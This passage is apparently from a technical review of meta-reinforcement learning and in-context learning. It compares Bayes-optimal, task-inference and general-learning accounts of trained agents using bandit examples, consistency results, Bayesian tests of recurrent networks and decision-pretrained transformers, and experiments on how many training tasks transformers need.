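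The agent also becomes sure of its mistake. After 100 pulls of the left arm with 60 wins, $L$ is 20 and the odds that left pays 0.9 are about $10^{19}$ to 1. Yet the probability of exactly 60 wins in 100 pulls from an arm that really paid 0.9 is only about $2 \times 10^{-15}$. The posterior measures only how well each hypothesis fits relative to the other, so it can strongly favour one even when both fit the data very badly.

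### Thompson sampling on the same task

Thompson sampling, the bandit form of posterior sampling, escapes this trap if it starts from a Beta(1,1) prior on each arm.

Suppose it has pulled left $n$ times and won about 60% of them, and knows by now that right pays about 0.8. It pulls left again only if the draw for left comes out above roughly 0.8. The probability of that shrinks approximately like $e^{-0.105n}$, where

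$0.105 \approx 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.2}$

measures how easily one can tell a 0.6 arm from a 0.8 arm. The count $n$ therefore grows more and more slowly, at a rate of about $e^{-0.105n}$ per pull, which gives $n \approx \ln(T)/0.105$ after $T$ pulls. At 0.2 lost each time, the regret is about $1.9 \ln T$. This is a sketch that ignores constants and early bad luck, but logarithmic regret is a standard result for Thompson sampling on bandits. The leading term is about 13 after 1,000 pulls and 18 after 10,000, while the odds agent has lost about 46 and 457.

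Thompson sampling avoids permanent mistakes because an arm it has rarely pulled keeps a wide posterior, so the agent occasionally draws a high value for that arm and pulls it again.

On the training tasks, the odds agent does better than Thompson sampling because its narrow prior was made for those tasks, while Thompson sampling's prior is broader. The odds agent's total expected regret never exceeds 0.625, however long it plays, but Thompson sampling's keeps growing, roughly as $0.46 \ln T$.

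The odds agent can settle permanently on an arm only if that arm gives a reward more than half the time, and this determines its behaviour on any other two-armed bandit.

| Rates (left, right) | What the odds agent does in the long run | Reward per pull | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | Settles on left | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | Settles on left | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.6, 0.8 | Settles on one arm, the wrong one in 8 of 35 runs | 0.75 | 0.80 |
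| 0.3, 0.1 | Switches for ever | 0.23 | 0.30 |

In the second row, the agent handles (0.6, 0.4) well with a prior of two tasks, even though training never included it. When designing a test, success on an unseen task is therefore not enough to show that an agent can learn new tasks.

### Consistency

Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call a meta-learning algorithm consistent if, in theory, it can find the optimal solution to any test task given unlimited experience. The odds agent is inconsistent because, in some runs on (0.6, 0.8), more experience only makes it more certain of the wrong answer.

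RL² is also inconsistent under this definition. Its weights are frozen at test time, and nothing guarantees that its hidden state can represent an unfamiliar task or that the frozen policy can interpret that state. A recurrent network that had learned to run Thompson sampling would do well on every bandit with fixed rates, but Xiong and colleagues would still call the method inconsistent because it lacks this guarantee.

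The usual contrast is with MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), which meta-trains a set of starting weights $\theta$. As *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes it, the agent plays some episodes of the new task and then changes its weights by a step of policy gradient:

$\phi = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$

where $J$ is the estimated return on the new task and $\alpha$ is the step size. To see why this carries over to unfamiliar tasks, take a bandit policy that pulls left with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is its only weight. If the arms pay $a$ and $b$, the exact gradient of expected reward with respect to $x$ is $p(1-p)(a-b)$. Its sign depends only on which arm pays more, so the policy moves towards the better arm whatever the rates, including (0.6, 0.8). It also moves slowly. From $p = 0.5$ with a step size of 1, one update on that task lowers the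 probability of pulling left from 0.5 to about 0.49.

In practice the agent has to estimate the gradient from a few noisy episodes. The tutorial calls the resulting guarantee rather weak and notes that a single step can make the policy worse. Xiong and colleagues likewise treat the consistency of these methods as a convention, because deep reinforcement learning algorithms typically haven't been proven consistent.

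The two kinds of agent differ in how they behave on tasks unlike their training, not in which functions they can approximate. Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, proved that one gradient step in a deep enough network with suitable starting weights can approximate any function of a task's data and a new input, provided that the order of the data doesn't matter. Recurrent networks can also approximate any such function. On an unfamiliar task, a gradient learner still follows the gradient of the new task's reward, while a frozen network responds in whatever way its weights produce.

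Xiong and colleagues measured this with a consistency score, which is 1 if the adapted agent does as well as one trained from scratch on the test task, and 0 if it does no better than an untrained network. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a hidden goal on the edge of a circle, with training goals in one quarter of the circle and test goals in another. MAML scored 0.80, RL² with frozen weights scored −0.49, and RL² with continued gradient updates on the test task scored 0.52. When reward appeared only near the goal, MAML scored 0.00, because it searched where training goals had been and never found any reward to learn from. The frozen agents adapted over only a few episodes, while the others could adapt for much longer, so these scores don't show what a frozen network might do with more time on the task. The RL² score with continued gradient updates is also little evidence of what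 the frozen network can do, since those updates train it further on the new task.

An agent can also be adaptable in one part and rigid in another. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*, Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020) built an agent that fits a short description of the current task by gradient descent and passes it to a policy. On an unfamiliar task, gradient descent keeps improving the description, but the result may be one the policy was not trained on. They therefore had to keep training the policy too, using old experience relabelled with the new task's predicted outcomes. A recurrent network could have the same weakness, tracking the evidence correctly but responding to it badly.

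A broad prior doesn't guarantee consistency either. The tally rule has the uniform prior over all rates, but on (0.6, 0.8) it never tries the right arm in one run out of eight. Let $q$ be the probability of never trying the right arm, starting from a tie with that arm untried. To avoid the right arm, the agent must first pick left (probability 0.5) and win (0.6). After that, wins on the left stay ahead of losses forever with probability 1/3, and the agent returns to a tie with probability 2/3. So $q = 0.3\,(1/3 + 2q/3)$, which gives $q = 1/8$. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) proves more generally that the greedy policies it studies almost surely commit to one arm, but the proof doesn't identify which.

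The historical survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) defines complete learning as identifying the better arm almost surely over an infinite run. This requires continued exploration, with each arm pulled infinitely often. A Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed number of pulls has no reason to explore that much, because late in the task the information gained is worth less than the reward given up. Inconsistency, the failure to learn completely, therefore doesn't prove that an agent only recognises its training tasks.

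### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

The two accounts may predict the same behaviour even on an unseen task, so a useful test needs a task on which their predictions differ. If an experimenter checked only whether the task was new, the odds agent's success on (0.6, 0.4) would look like general learning. The experimenter should work out what the exact Bayesian agent for the training distribution would do, and then choose tasks where that agent fails.

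Poor performance on an unfamiliar task is evidence for task inference only if the errors match those the training prior predicts. For example, in 100 runs of 1,000 pulls on (0.6, 0.8), a network that matched the odds agent would finish on the worse arm in about 23 runs. By the end of a run, Thompson sampling would pull the worse arm about once in a hundred pulls. A network that failed in another way, such as by always pulling left, would fit neither account.

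The runs also have to be long. By the rough figures above, the odds agent's average loss stays below Thompson sampling's for the first couple of hundred pulls, so a short test could favour the agent that will never correct its mistake. A score taken only at the end can't separate learning from zero-shot generalization. Kirsch and colleagues therefore subtracted the accuracy of the first prediction in a sequence from that of the last. They did this for a seen task to detect task identification, for an unseen task to detect learning within a family, and for a task built from a different dataset to detect learning across families.

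An experimenter can also write a history by hand and see which action the agent takes next. Suppose the history has six wins and two losses on the left, and three wins and no losses on the right. The odds rule has $L = 1$ and pulls left with 90% confidence. The tally rule estimates 0.7 for left and 0.8 for right, and pulls right. If the agent makes those eleven pulls on the training tasks, results like these come up about eight times in 100,000. The network has therefore had almost no training on such histories, so its choice shows how it generalises. Any history that separates the two accounts this clearly will be rare in training, because a well-trained network has to follow the narrow optimum on common histories.

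Performance on the training tasks also gives some evidence of which a network is doing. A network with a total regret near 0.625 on the swapped bandits has exploited the fact that a loss on one arm is as informative as a win on the other. A network whose regret keeps growing on those tasks is either poorly trained or using a broader learning rule.

The most direct experiment varies only the training distribution. If the network only identifies tasks, adding (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) to the training set should fix its behaviour on those two bandits but not on others for which the enlarged prior is still wrong. If it has learned a procedure for the whole family, its performance should depend little on which bandits it trained on, provided there were enough of them, though how many are enough has to be found by experiment.

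### When the prior covers everything

Recognising a known task is hardest to distinguish from learning a new one when the training distribution is very broad. Suppose the training bandits cover all pairs of payout rates evenly and the network reaches the optimum. Identifying the bandit and learning it from scratch then both mean counting each arm's wins and losses. They are the same computation, so no test on a bandit with fixed rates can tell them apart.

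In theory, one can widen the prior further to cover every task that a computer program can simulate, giving each task a weight of $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The bound from the previous section, $\log(1/p(m^*))$, then limits the excess prediction loss on any such task to $k \ln 2$. This limit is finite for every task, so a predictor with this prior would eventually predict well on all of them. According to the general-learning account, the agent improves on tasks outside the training distribution, but with this prior no task that a program can simulate is outside it.

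The first of three remaining disagreements concerns speed. A task with a 20-bit program adds at most about 14 nats of log loss, while the bound for a 1,000-bit program is 693. An agent with only 100 pulls may behave as though the second task had no prior weight. Whether a prior covers a task therefore depends on how long the agent has to learn it, and two agents whose priors include the same tasks can differ greatly in what they can learn in practice.

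The bound also concerns prediction, but getting high reward requires exploration too. An agent with a broad prior can stop sampling an arm before it has learned the arm's average reward. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) calls this incomplete learning and traces the term to work from 1974 and 1984. The agent can then predict the results of its own pulls accurately without ever learning that another arm is better.

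The last disagreement is over what lets an agent handle a wide range of tasks. No real network can compute a sum over all programs, and no real training set contains every task. Task inference easily explains a network that handles all bandits after training on all bandits. If a network trains on only a few dozen but still handles them all, something other than the training prior accounts for its success on the rest, presumably the architecture or the way gradient descent generalises. The second result would be much stronger evidence for general learning, even if the two networks behaved identically on every test.

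## Do trained agents behave like Bayesian reasoners?

On small tasks, trained recurrent agents earn about as much reward as a Bayes-optimal agent, and their predictions almost match those of exact Bayesian inference. More detailed tests show deviations in the memory of recurrent agents and in the action probabilities of decision-pretrained transformers. The published tests measure the size of these deviations poorly, and a Bayesian agent would also fail some of the tests if its prior were broader than the training distribution.

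### Recurrent agents on 14 small tasks

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) checked whether trained networks reach the optimum that Ortega and colleagues had derived. They used ten kinds of prediction task with log loss and four kinds of two-armed bandit, all with known Bayesian solutions.

| Kind of task | What differs between tasks | Priors |
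|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Probability of heads | Beta(1,1), Beta(0.5,0.5), Beta(1,5) |
| Draws with three possible outcomes | The three probabilities | Dirichlet(1,1,1), (1,1,0.1), (0.5,0.5,0.5) |
| Exponentially distributed values | Rate | Gamma(1,0.5), Gamma(5,1) |
| Normally distributed values | Mean | Normal(0,1), Normal(1,1) |
| Bandit with wins and losses | Payoff rate of each arm | Beta(1,1) for both arms; Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2) |
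| Bandit with normally distributed rewards | Mean reward of each arm | Normal(0,1); Normal(0,0.1) |

The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, and the Gamma distribution covers positive numbers.

Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with new task parameters drawn from the prior, such as a pair of payoff rates. The network had an LSTM layer between two ordinary layers, with 32 units per layer for prediction and 256 for bandits. Mikulik and colleagues trained it ten times on each kind of task, from different random starting weights, and compared the trained networks with the Bayes-optimal agent over 500 episodes.

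For predictions, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected extra log loss from using the network's probabilities when the Bayesian ones are correct. For bandits, they compared only total reward, because optimal policies can differ in how they choose between equally good arms. The reference player followed the Gittins index, which is exactly optimal only for endless play. With a discount factor of 0.95, about 36% of the total discounted weight in an endless game falls after pull 20, so the reference was only approximately optimal.

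By both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents. The ten runs on each task differed early in training but converged on nearly the same behaviour. The networks also stayed close to the Bayesian solution when tested for 30 steps, ten more than in training, so the updating rule they learned generalises at least slightly beyond the training length.

Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks that had no recurrent memory and received only a window of recent steps as input. Short windows hurt performance badly. A window as long as the episode almost fully restored performance on some tasks, such as the draws with three outcomes, but performance on other tasks levelled off lower.

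### Comparing memory states

Two agents can behave alike and still compute different things, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states. They adapted the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if every state of the second has a counterpart in the first, and if the same input, given to both machines in matching states, produces the same output and leads to matching states again.

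For coin flips, the Bayesian agent's state is a pair of counts, while the network's state is a list of 64 numbers, or 512 in the bandits. Mikulik and colleagues gave both agents the same histories and reduced the network's state to its two to four main directions of variation. They then trained a small neural network to translate one agent's states into the other's. In a good simulation, the translated states and the outputs they produce both closely match the actual ones.

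Translating the network's states into the Bayesian agent's succeeded on both measures, but states translated in the other direction often led to wrong outputs. According to Mikulik and colleagues, the likely reason is that the network's memory holds more than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the Bayesian agent the same counts, two heads and one tail, but may leave the network in two different states. Translating those counts back into a network state can produce only one result.

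The method may also contribute to the mismatch. To place a Bayesian state in the network, it uses the map to set values along the few main directions and sets all the others to their averages. In the trained networks, those other directions account for 3% to 12% of the variation.

In the bandit tasks, the map often recovered the Bayesian agent's counts from a randomly initialised network about as accurately as from a trained one. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random recurrent network gives almost every history its own memory state, so a flexible map can recover any fact about the history. Being able to decode a posterior from a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Comparing outputs is more informative, because an untrained network's outputs don't depend on the counts as the Bayesian agent's do.

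### The reviewers' doubts

Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), were mostly favourable but questioned how much the experiments could show. One reviewer found the main result unsurprising, because training should find the optimal policy if the network can represent it and the training feedback favours it. The same reviewer thought that experiments on a two-armed bandit with 100 million training steps showed little about task distributions that nobody can solve exactly, and that meta-learning was probably "just learning a better prior".

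Another reviewer asked why anyone would expect a different outcome on such simple problems, and wanted to see rival hypotheses and experiments that could distinguish between them. The reviewer also noted that the networks were tested only on the kinds of task they had trained on, and suspected that the mismatch in memory states would lead to different behaviour on other tasks.

One of the remaining two reviewers argued that the map was flexible enough to create some of the similarity by itself, and that a comparison with a limited-memory agent would help. The published version includes such agents. The other reviewer wanted a comparison with standard gradient descent, and asked whether it mattered that the trained network had generated the bandit histories for the internal comparison. Three of the four reviewers raised their scores after the reply.

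Of these points, the request for rival hypotheses matters most to the dispute between task inference and general learning, because the design could not separate the memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only the training tasks, from the generalizing predictor. Mikulik and colleagues drew every task afresh from a continuous prior. At 20 pulls per task, 100 million steps amount to at least five million different bandits. With uniform payoff rates, about 50,000 of those fall in any 0.1-by-0.1 square of possible rate pairs. An average over that many training bandits is practically the same as an average over all possible ones, so the two predictors give the same answers, and a network that matches one also matches the other.

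The study therefore supports the claim that training produces the Bayesian solution on these tasks. But because the priors are so broad, the result fits both the task-inference and the general-learning account.

### Agents that learn to predict

Surplus memory states did no visible harm in the tasks Mikulik and colleagues studied. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the simulation test on a wider range of tasks and found cases where both an agent's memory and its reward fell short of Bayes-optimal.

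One study compared two agents with the same layer sizes. The first was an RL² network, whose memory and policy both learn from reward. In the second, the recurrent part learned only by predicting the next observation and reward, and a separate policy network chose actions from the resulting summary. The study's title refers to predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input.

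The six kinds of task included the ordinary two-armed bandit, bandits whose arms switch between good and bad states, and a cart that has to find a hidden goal. In another, called Tiger, one of two doors hides a treasure worth 10 and the other hides a tiger, which gives a reward of −100. Listening gives a noisy clue and a reward of −1. If clues are right 70% of the time, opening a door after one clue has an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23. The agent needs to be about 91% sure for opening a door to have a positive expected reward, which takes three clues in agreement (93%).

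On most tasks, both agents came close to the Bayes-optimal return, but the predictive agent's states were closer to the Bayesian beliefs. RL² clearly fell behind on two tasks. One was a version of Tiger with a moving tiger and unreliable clues. The other resembled the earlier bandit with an informative eleventh arm. One of the first ten arms pays 5, the other nine pay 1, and the eleventh pays a small amount that encodes the number of the good arm, so a payout of 0.3 means the third arm is good. The Bayes-optimal policy for this task is simple to describe, and RL²'s objective favours it. RL² learned to pull the eleventh arm first but then didn't use the information consistently.

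Kuo and colleagues also tried letting the reward signal train the recurrent part of the predictive agent. This brought its states no closer to the Bayesian ones, so the improvement seems to come from prediction. Removing a penalty that keeps the summary compact made its states match the Bayesian ones less closely on most tasks.

The predictive agent also did better than RL² when the clues became more accurate. After training on the moving-tiger task with clues that were right 70% of the time, it scored −15.9 on average in a test where they were right 80% of the time, while RL² scored −25.6. An exact Bayesian agent that assumed 70% accuracy would probably also do fairly well in this test, since its main mistake would be to listen more than necessary. The result suggests that prediction brings an agent closer to correct inference, which is a weaker claim than saying the agent can learn tasks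 outside the training family.

### Are recurrent agents overconfident?

A Bayesian agent's uncertainty about a fixed task should shrink as evidence accumulates, and its beliefs should change less and less. RL² doesn't output a measure of uncertainty, so de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, estimated one from the hidden state. They used the Laplace approximation, which replaces an unknown distribution with a bell curve centred on its peak. Here the hidden state serves as the centre. In the simplest case, the inverse covariance, which is large when the curve is narrow, is

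$\Lambda_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} J_i J_i^\top$

where $J_i$ describes how much the network's output for the $i$-th past step changes when the hidden state changes slightly. The more sensitive the output, the narrower the curve.

De Vries and colleagues trained agents on a five-armed bandit for 50 pulls and on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal for 100 steps. They used 30 random initialisations and 128 test tasks. In the agents trained without an explicit distribution, the estimated uncertainty fell steadily, while the divergence between one step's distribution and the next kept growing. They concluded that these agents become more confident without settling on an answer.

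Part of this pattern may come from the approximation. Each step adds a non-negative term to the inverse covariance, so the curve tends to narrow regardless of what the network has learned. When the curve is narrow, even a small shift of its centre produces a large divergence. In one dimension, a shift of 0.1 contributes 0.5 to the divergence if the variance is 0.01, and 5 if the variance is 0.001. The finding that the hidden state keeps moving is solid, but a correct Bayesian agent's state could keep moving too. For example, the tally rule's counts rise with every pull, although its estimated rates hardly change after 1,000 pulls.

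De Vries and colleagues also caution that the approximation assumes the hidden state is at the peak of the posterior, which training doesn't guarantee. Of the variants they applied after training, only the one that accumulated these terms gave informative results, while the others stayed roughly flat. The plain recurrent agents still earned the most reward during training, ahead of the agents that represented their uncertainty explicitly.

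### Two tests for posterior samplers

Decision-pretrained transformers (DPTs) should act as posterior samplers if they fit their training distribution exactly. Chen and colleagues tested whether they do. Their definition of a posterior sampler is broad. It covers any model whose probability of action $a$ after the record $D$ has the form

$\pi(a \mid D) = \int K(a \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$

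for some prior over tasks $\theta$ and some fixed rule $K$ that gives the action probabilities for each task. Thompson sampling is the case where $K$ always picks the best arm. From this definition they derived two properties that every posterior sampler must have.

Sufficient-statistic invariance means that an agent has the same action probabilities after any two histories with the same sufficient summary, such as the number of pulls and wins on each arm, even if the results came in a different order. Whether order can be ignored depends on the assumed distribution of rewards. If payoff rates could drift, for example, a Bayesian agent would also take the order into account.

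The martingale property means that imagined evidence can't change a belief on average. In the earlier example with uniform win rates and a single win on the left, the probability that left is the better arm was 2/3. Now imagine another pull on the left. The posterior predicts a win with probability 2/3, which would raise the figure to 3/4, and a loss with probability 1/3, which would lower it to 1/2. The average is

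$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{3}$

which is the starting value. An imagined pull on the right gives the same average.

The idea of testing networks this way comes from *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), which applied it to language models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. In one experiment, each model was given 50 coin flips and continued the sequence. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more common over 100 flips. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated in others.

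Falck and colleagues expected some failures on long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, the chance of at least one slip is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore focused on short continuations and on violations too large for such slips to explain. They tested models from 2023 or earlier that had been trained mainly on general text, so the results don't carry over directly to agents meta-trained on bandits.

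### How decision-pretrained transformers did

Chen and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on bandits with win-or-lose rewards, bandits with normally distributed rewards, and linear bandits, where known features of the arms determine their average payoffs. The first two kinds had five arms and 80,000 training tasks, and the linear bandits had ten arms and 800,000 training tasks.

A standard DPT predicts only actions, so it can't generate the simulated rewards that the martingale test requires. Chen and colleagues therefore added two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ learns to predict the optimal action and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling.

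They tested invariance on 5,000 independent tasks and records for each condition. To alter a record without changing its summary, they either sorted the pulls from lowest to highest reward or replaced each arm's rewards with new values that had the same average. The second method isn't possible when rewards can only be 0 or 1. For the martingale property, they fixed one starting record per setting, let the model continue it 5,000 times with its own predicted actions and rewards, and compared the average action probabilities before and after.

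| Model | Invariance tests | Martingale tests |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | Fails all 56 | Not applicable |
| DPT′ | Fails all 56 | Fails all 80 |
| GDPT | Fails all 56 | Fails 78 of 80 |

The significance level was 0.05. GDPT passed twice, both times in bandits with wins and losses and on records it had collected itself. Both passes were narrow, with p-values of 0.099 (50 pulls, continued for 100) and 0.094 (100 pulls, continued for 400). Several failures in that column were also narrow, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and would no longer count as failures after a correction for 80 tests.

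Sensitivity to the order of the context is not the main cause of the violations. Because transformers take each item's position in the context as an input, Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ for the bandits with normally distributed rewards so that order could not affect the output. Sorting then changed nothing, as the design guaranteed, but both models still failed every replacement test, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test.

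### How large are the violations?

Many of the p-values are below $10^{-100}$, which says very little about the size of the deviations. With two arms, the test statistic would be

$T^2 = N \left(\frac{\text{average shift}}{\text{standard deviation of the shifts}}\right)^2$

where $N$ is the number of samples. It grows in proportion to $N$, so with enough samples even a tiny systematic shift becomes significant. For five arms and 5,000 samples, the test rejects once the average shift exceeds about 4% of a standard deviation, in whichever combination of action probabilities shows it most clearly. A p-value of $10^{-100}$ corresponds to about 0.3 standard deviations.

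The p-value also doesn't measure the size of a standard deviation in probability. An average shift of 0.1 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives the same p-value as a shift of 10 points with a standard deviation of 20, though only the second would matter much for behaviour. The test can also miss large deviations. If sorting raised an action's probability by 20 points on half the records and lowered it by 20 on the other half, the average shift would be zero.

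Chen and colleagues also measured reward, and by that measure the models look much closer to Thompson sampling. In the bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, and DPT′ came close when it acted on a given record. Their action probabilities still differed from Thompson sampling's, which is possible because many choices barely affect the expected reward. If two arms have expected rewards of 0.70 and 0.69, moving 20 percentage points of probability from one to the other changes the expected reward by 0.002 per pull.

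These results are compatible with those of Mikulik and colleagues, whose bandit measure counted only differences in reward. A model that matched Thompson sampling's reward would have passed even if it failed every invariance test. Mikulik and colleagues' evidence on memory states also suggests that recurrent networks don't fully ignore the order of outcomes.

The altered records may exaggerate the problem, because they look unlike anything in training. For example, if 50 random pulls include 25 wins, all the losses would come first in only about one of every $10^{14}$ records. The replacement values had a standard deviation of up to 0.58, compared with 0.3 for real rewards around their mean. Training barely constrains how a network responds to such records, as with the all-heads sequence discussed earlier. A model could therefore fail these tests and still be close to Bayesian on typical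 records.

The martingale results for DPT′ are also weaker evidence because its reward output learns only from the rewards of optimal arms, so it predicts an arm's reward given that the arm is the best one. In the example with one win on the left, the left arm wins 2/3 of the time on average, but 3/4 of the time if it is the better arm. The right arm also wins 3/4 of the time if it is the better one. A perfectly trained DPT′ would therefore predict too many wins. One imagined pull would lower its average probability for left from 0.667 to 0.653, a drop that a test with 5,000 samples would easily detect, so DPT′ could fail the test even if it fitted its training data exactly. GDPT's results are better evidence because it learns from the rewards of the arms that Thompson sampling pulled, which avoids this flaw.

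### Bayes-optimal agents can fail the martingale test

A posterior sampler's action probabilities have the martingale property because they are averages over the posterior. A Bayes-optimal agent's action probabilities don't have it, because they also depend on how much the agent would learn from an action and how many pulls remain.

In the earlier bandit with two pulls and a known left arm, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the uncertain right arm first and pulls it again only after a win, which happens half the time. Its average probability of pulling right therefore drops from 1 to 0.5, even though its inference is exact. Its belief about the right arm does obey the martingale property, because the arm's expected payoff rate starts at 1/2 and becomes 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability.

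If an RL² agent's actions failed a martingale test, that would be no evidence against Bayesian reasoning. The test would have to use the agent's predictions, for instance through an added reward output. A Bayes-optimal agent's choice depends only on the posterior and the number of pulls left, so sufficient-statistic invariance still applies to its actions, except when two arms are equally good.

Even a failed invariance test doesn't establish which kind of learner a network is. A Bayesian agent whose prior allowed for drifting payoffs would give recent results more weight, so sorting the record of results would change its choices. An agent that was unsure how noisy the rewards are would respond if they were replaced with more widely spread ones. Chen and colleagues argue that the Gaussian reward outputs of DPT′ and GDPT satisfy the test's assumptions by design, but the form of an output layer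 doesn't determine how the rest of the network weighs past rewards. Both agents have broader priors than the training distribution and could adapt to more kinds of task than an agent that passed. A network that had fitted its training tasks imperfectly could also fail the test in the same way.

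## How many training tasks does it take before unseen tasks can be learned?

In controlled experiments, a transformer needs from about 100 to about 65,000 distinct training tasks before it can learn unseen tasks of the same family. The number depends on the kind of task, the size of the network and the length of training, and in some experiments the ability disappears if training continues. Nearly all of these measurements come from networks that make predictions rather than agents that act.

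Mikulik and colleagues drew a new task for every training episode, so the memorizing predictor and the generalizing predictor gave nearly the same answers. An experimenter can distinguish the two by reusing a fixed, limited set of tasks throughout training.

### Regression with a fixed set of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, applied this design to linear regression. Each task is a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. Each example pairs an input $x$ of eight random numbers with an output $y = w^\top x + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 0.25. The transformer reads up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each output from the examples before it. Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew $M$ task vectors from a standard normal distribution. Every training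 sequence used one of those $M$ vectors, with new inputs and new noise. They trained for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in all, and tried values of $M$ up to $2^{20}$, about a million.

Linear regression is convenient because both ideal predictors have exact formulas. The memorizing predictor estimates the task vector as

$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j (y_j - w_i^\top x_j)^2$

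where $E_i$ is the total squared error that training task $i$ would make on the examples so far and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This is an average of the $M$ training vectors, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$

Here the rows of $X$ are the inputs so far and $y$ contains their outputs. The term $\sigma^2 I$ pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, the average of the normal distribution that the tasks came from. Ridge regression also gives the exact Bayesian estimate, using that whole distribution as the prior.

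An example with a single slope shows how much the two can differ. Suppose training included only the slopes 0.5 and 2, and the new task has slope 1.2. For simplicity, let every example have $x = 1$ and $y = 1.2$.

| Examples seen | Memorizing predictor's slope | Generalizing predictor's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

After one example, the memorizing predictor is closer by chance. With more examples, the memorizing predictor settles on 0.5, because 1.2 is closer to 0.5 than to 2. The odds rule made the same kind of mistake on the bandit with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.8.

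### Where the threshold lies

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely matched the memorizing predictor's. The transformer did very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As Raventós and colleagues added more tasks, its error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, well before the memorizing predictor's did.

That improvement is gradual, so Raventós and colleagues found a threshold another way, by keeping the set of tasks fixed and giving the network more sequences from each. For $M$ from $2^{10}$ to $2^{14}$ (1,024 to 16,384 tasks), the extra sequences moved the network's predictions away from ridge regression. From $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks upwards, they moved the predictions closer to it, although more sequences per task would be expected to favour the memorizing predictor at any $M$. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768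 tasks. Even at 32,768 tasks, the network saw each task in about 3,900 sequences, so it had ample opportunity to memorize. The threshold was in the same place when they doubled the number of training steps instead of the batch size.

The threshold rises slowly with the dimension of the problem. With a constant signal-to-noise ratio and a larger transformer, it was roughly $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions, $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32. The space of possible tasks grows much faster. The signs of the components of $w$ alone can be combined in 256 ways in 8 dimensions and about 4.3 billion ways in 32. No practical training set covers such a space. Even with a million tasks, the memorizing predictor moved further from ridge regression as the dimension rose, while the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at all three sizes.

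The network may do well on new tasks because it memorizes imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each point in the memorizing predictor's prior with a small bell curve, whose width they tuned for the best results on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this smoothed predictor at intermediate values of $M$, so imprecise memorization can't account for all of its success.

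Other training choices moved the threshold too:

- A smaller transformer, with four layers instead of eight and half the width, had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks.
- Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised its threshold, presumably because a larger network can store more tasks. Extra width made no difference to the larger one.
- Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

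Raventós and colleagues call the result above the threshold non-Bayesian because the Bayesian predictor for the training distribution memorizes the training tasks and has the lowest possible training loss. Their networks solved new tasks only because they did not reach that minimum.

### Eight thousand versions of the same images

Kirsch and colleagues had found a similar transition a year earlier in image classification, where they had to create the tasks themselves from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. For each task they drew a random matrix, which scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way, and a random reshuffling of the ten labels. In one task, scrambled images of a 3 might carry the label 7. The transformer reads a sequence of labeled images and predicts the label of the next one.

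The baseline was an ordinary classifier that sees one image at a time and so can't use earlier examples. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, as expected if it stored each task separately. A small transformer could also fit only a limited number of tasks. But a large enough transformer trained on at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks could fit a seemingly unlimited number, and it also worked on scrambles it had never seen.

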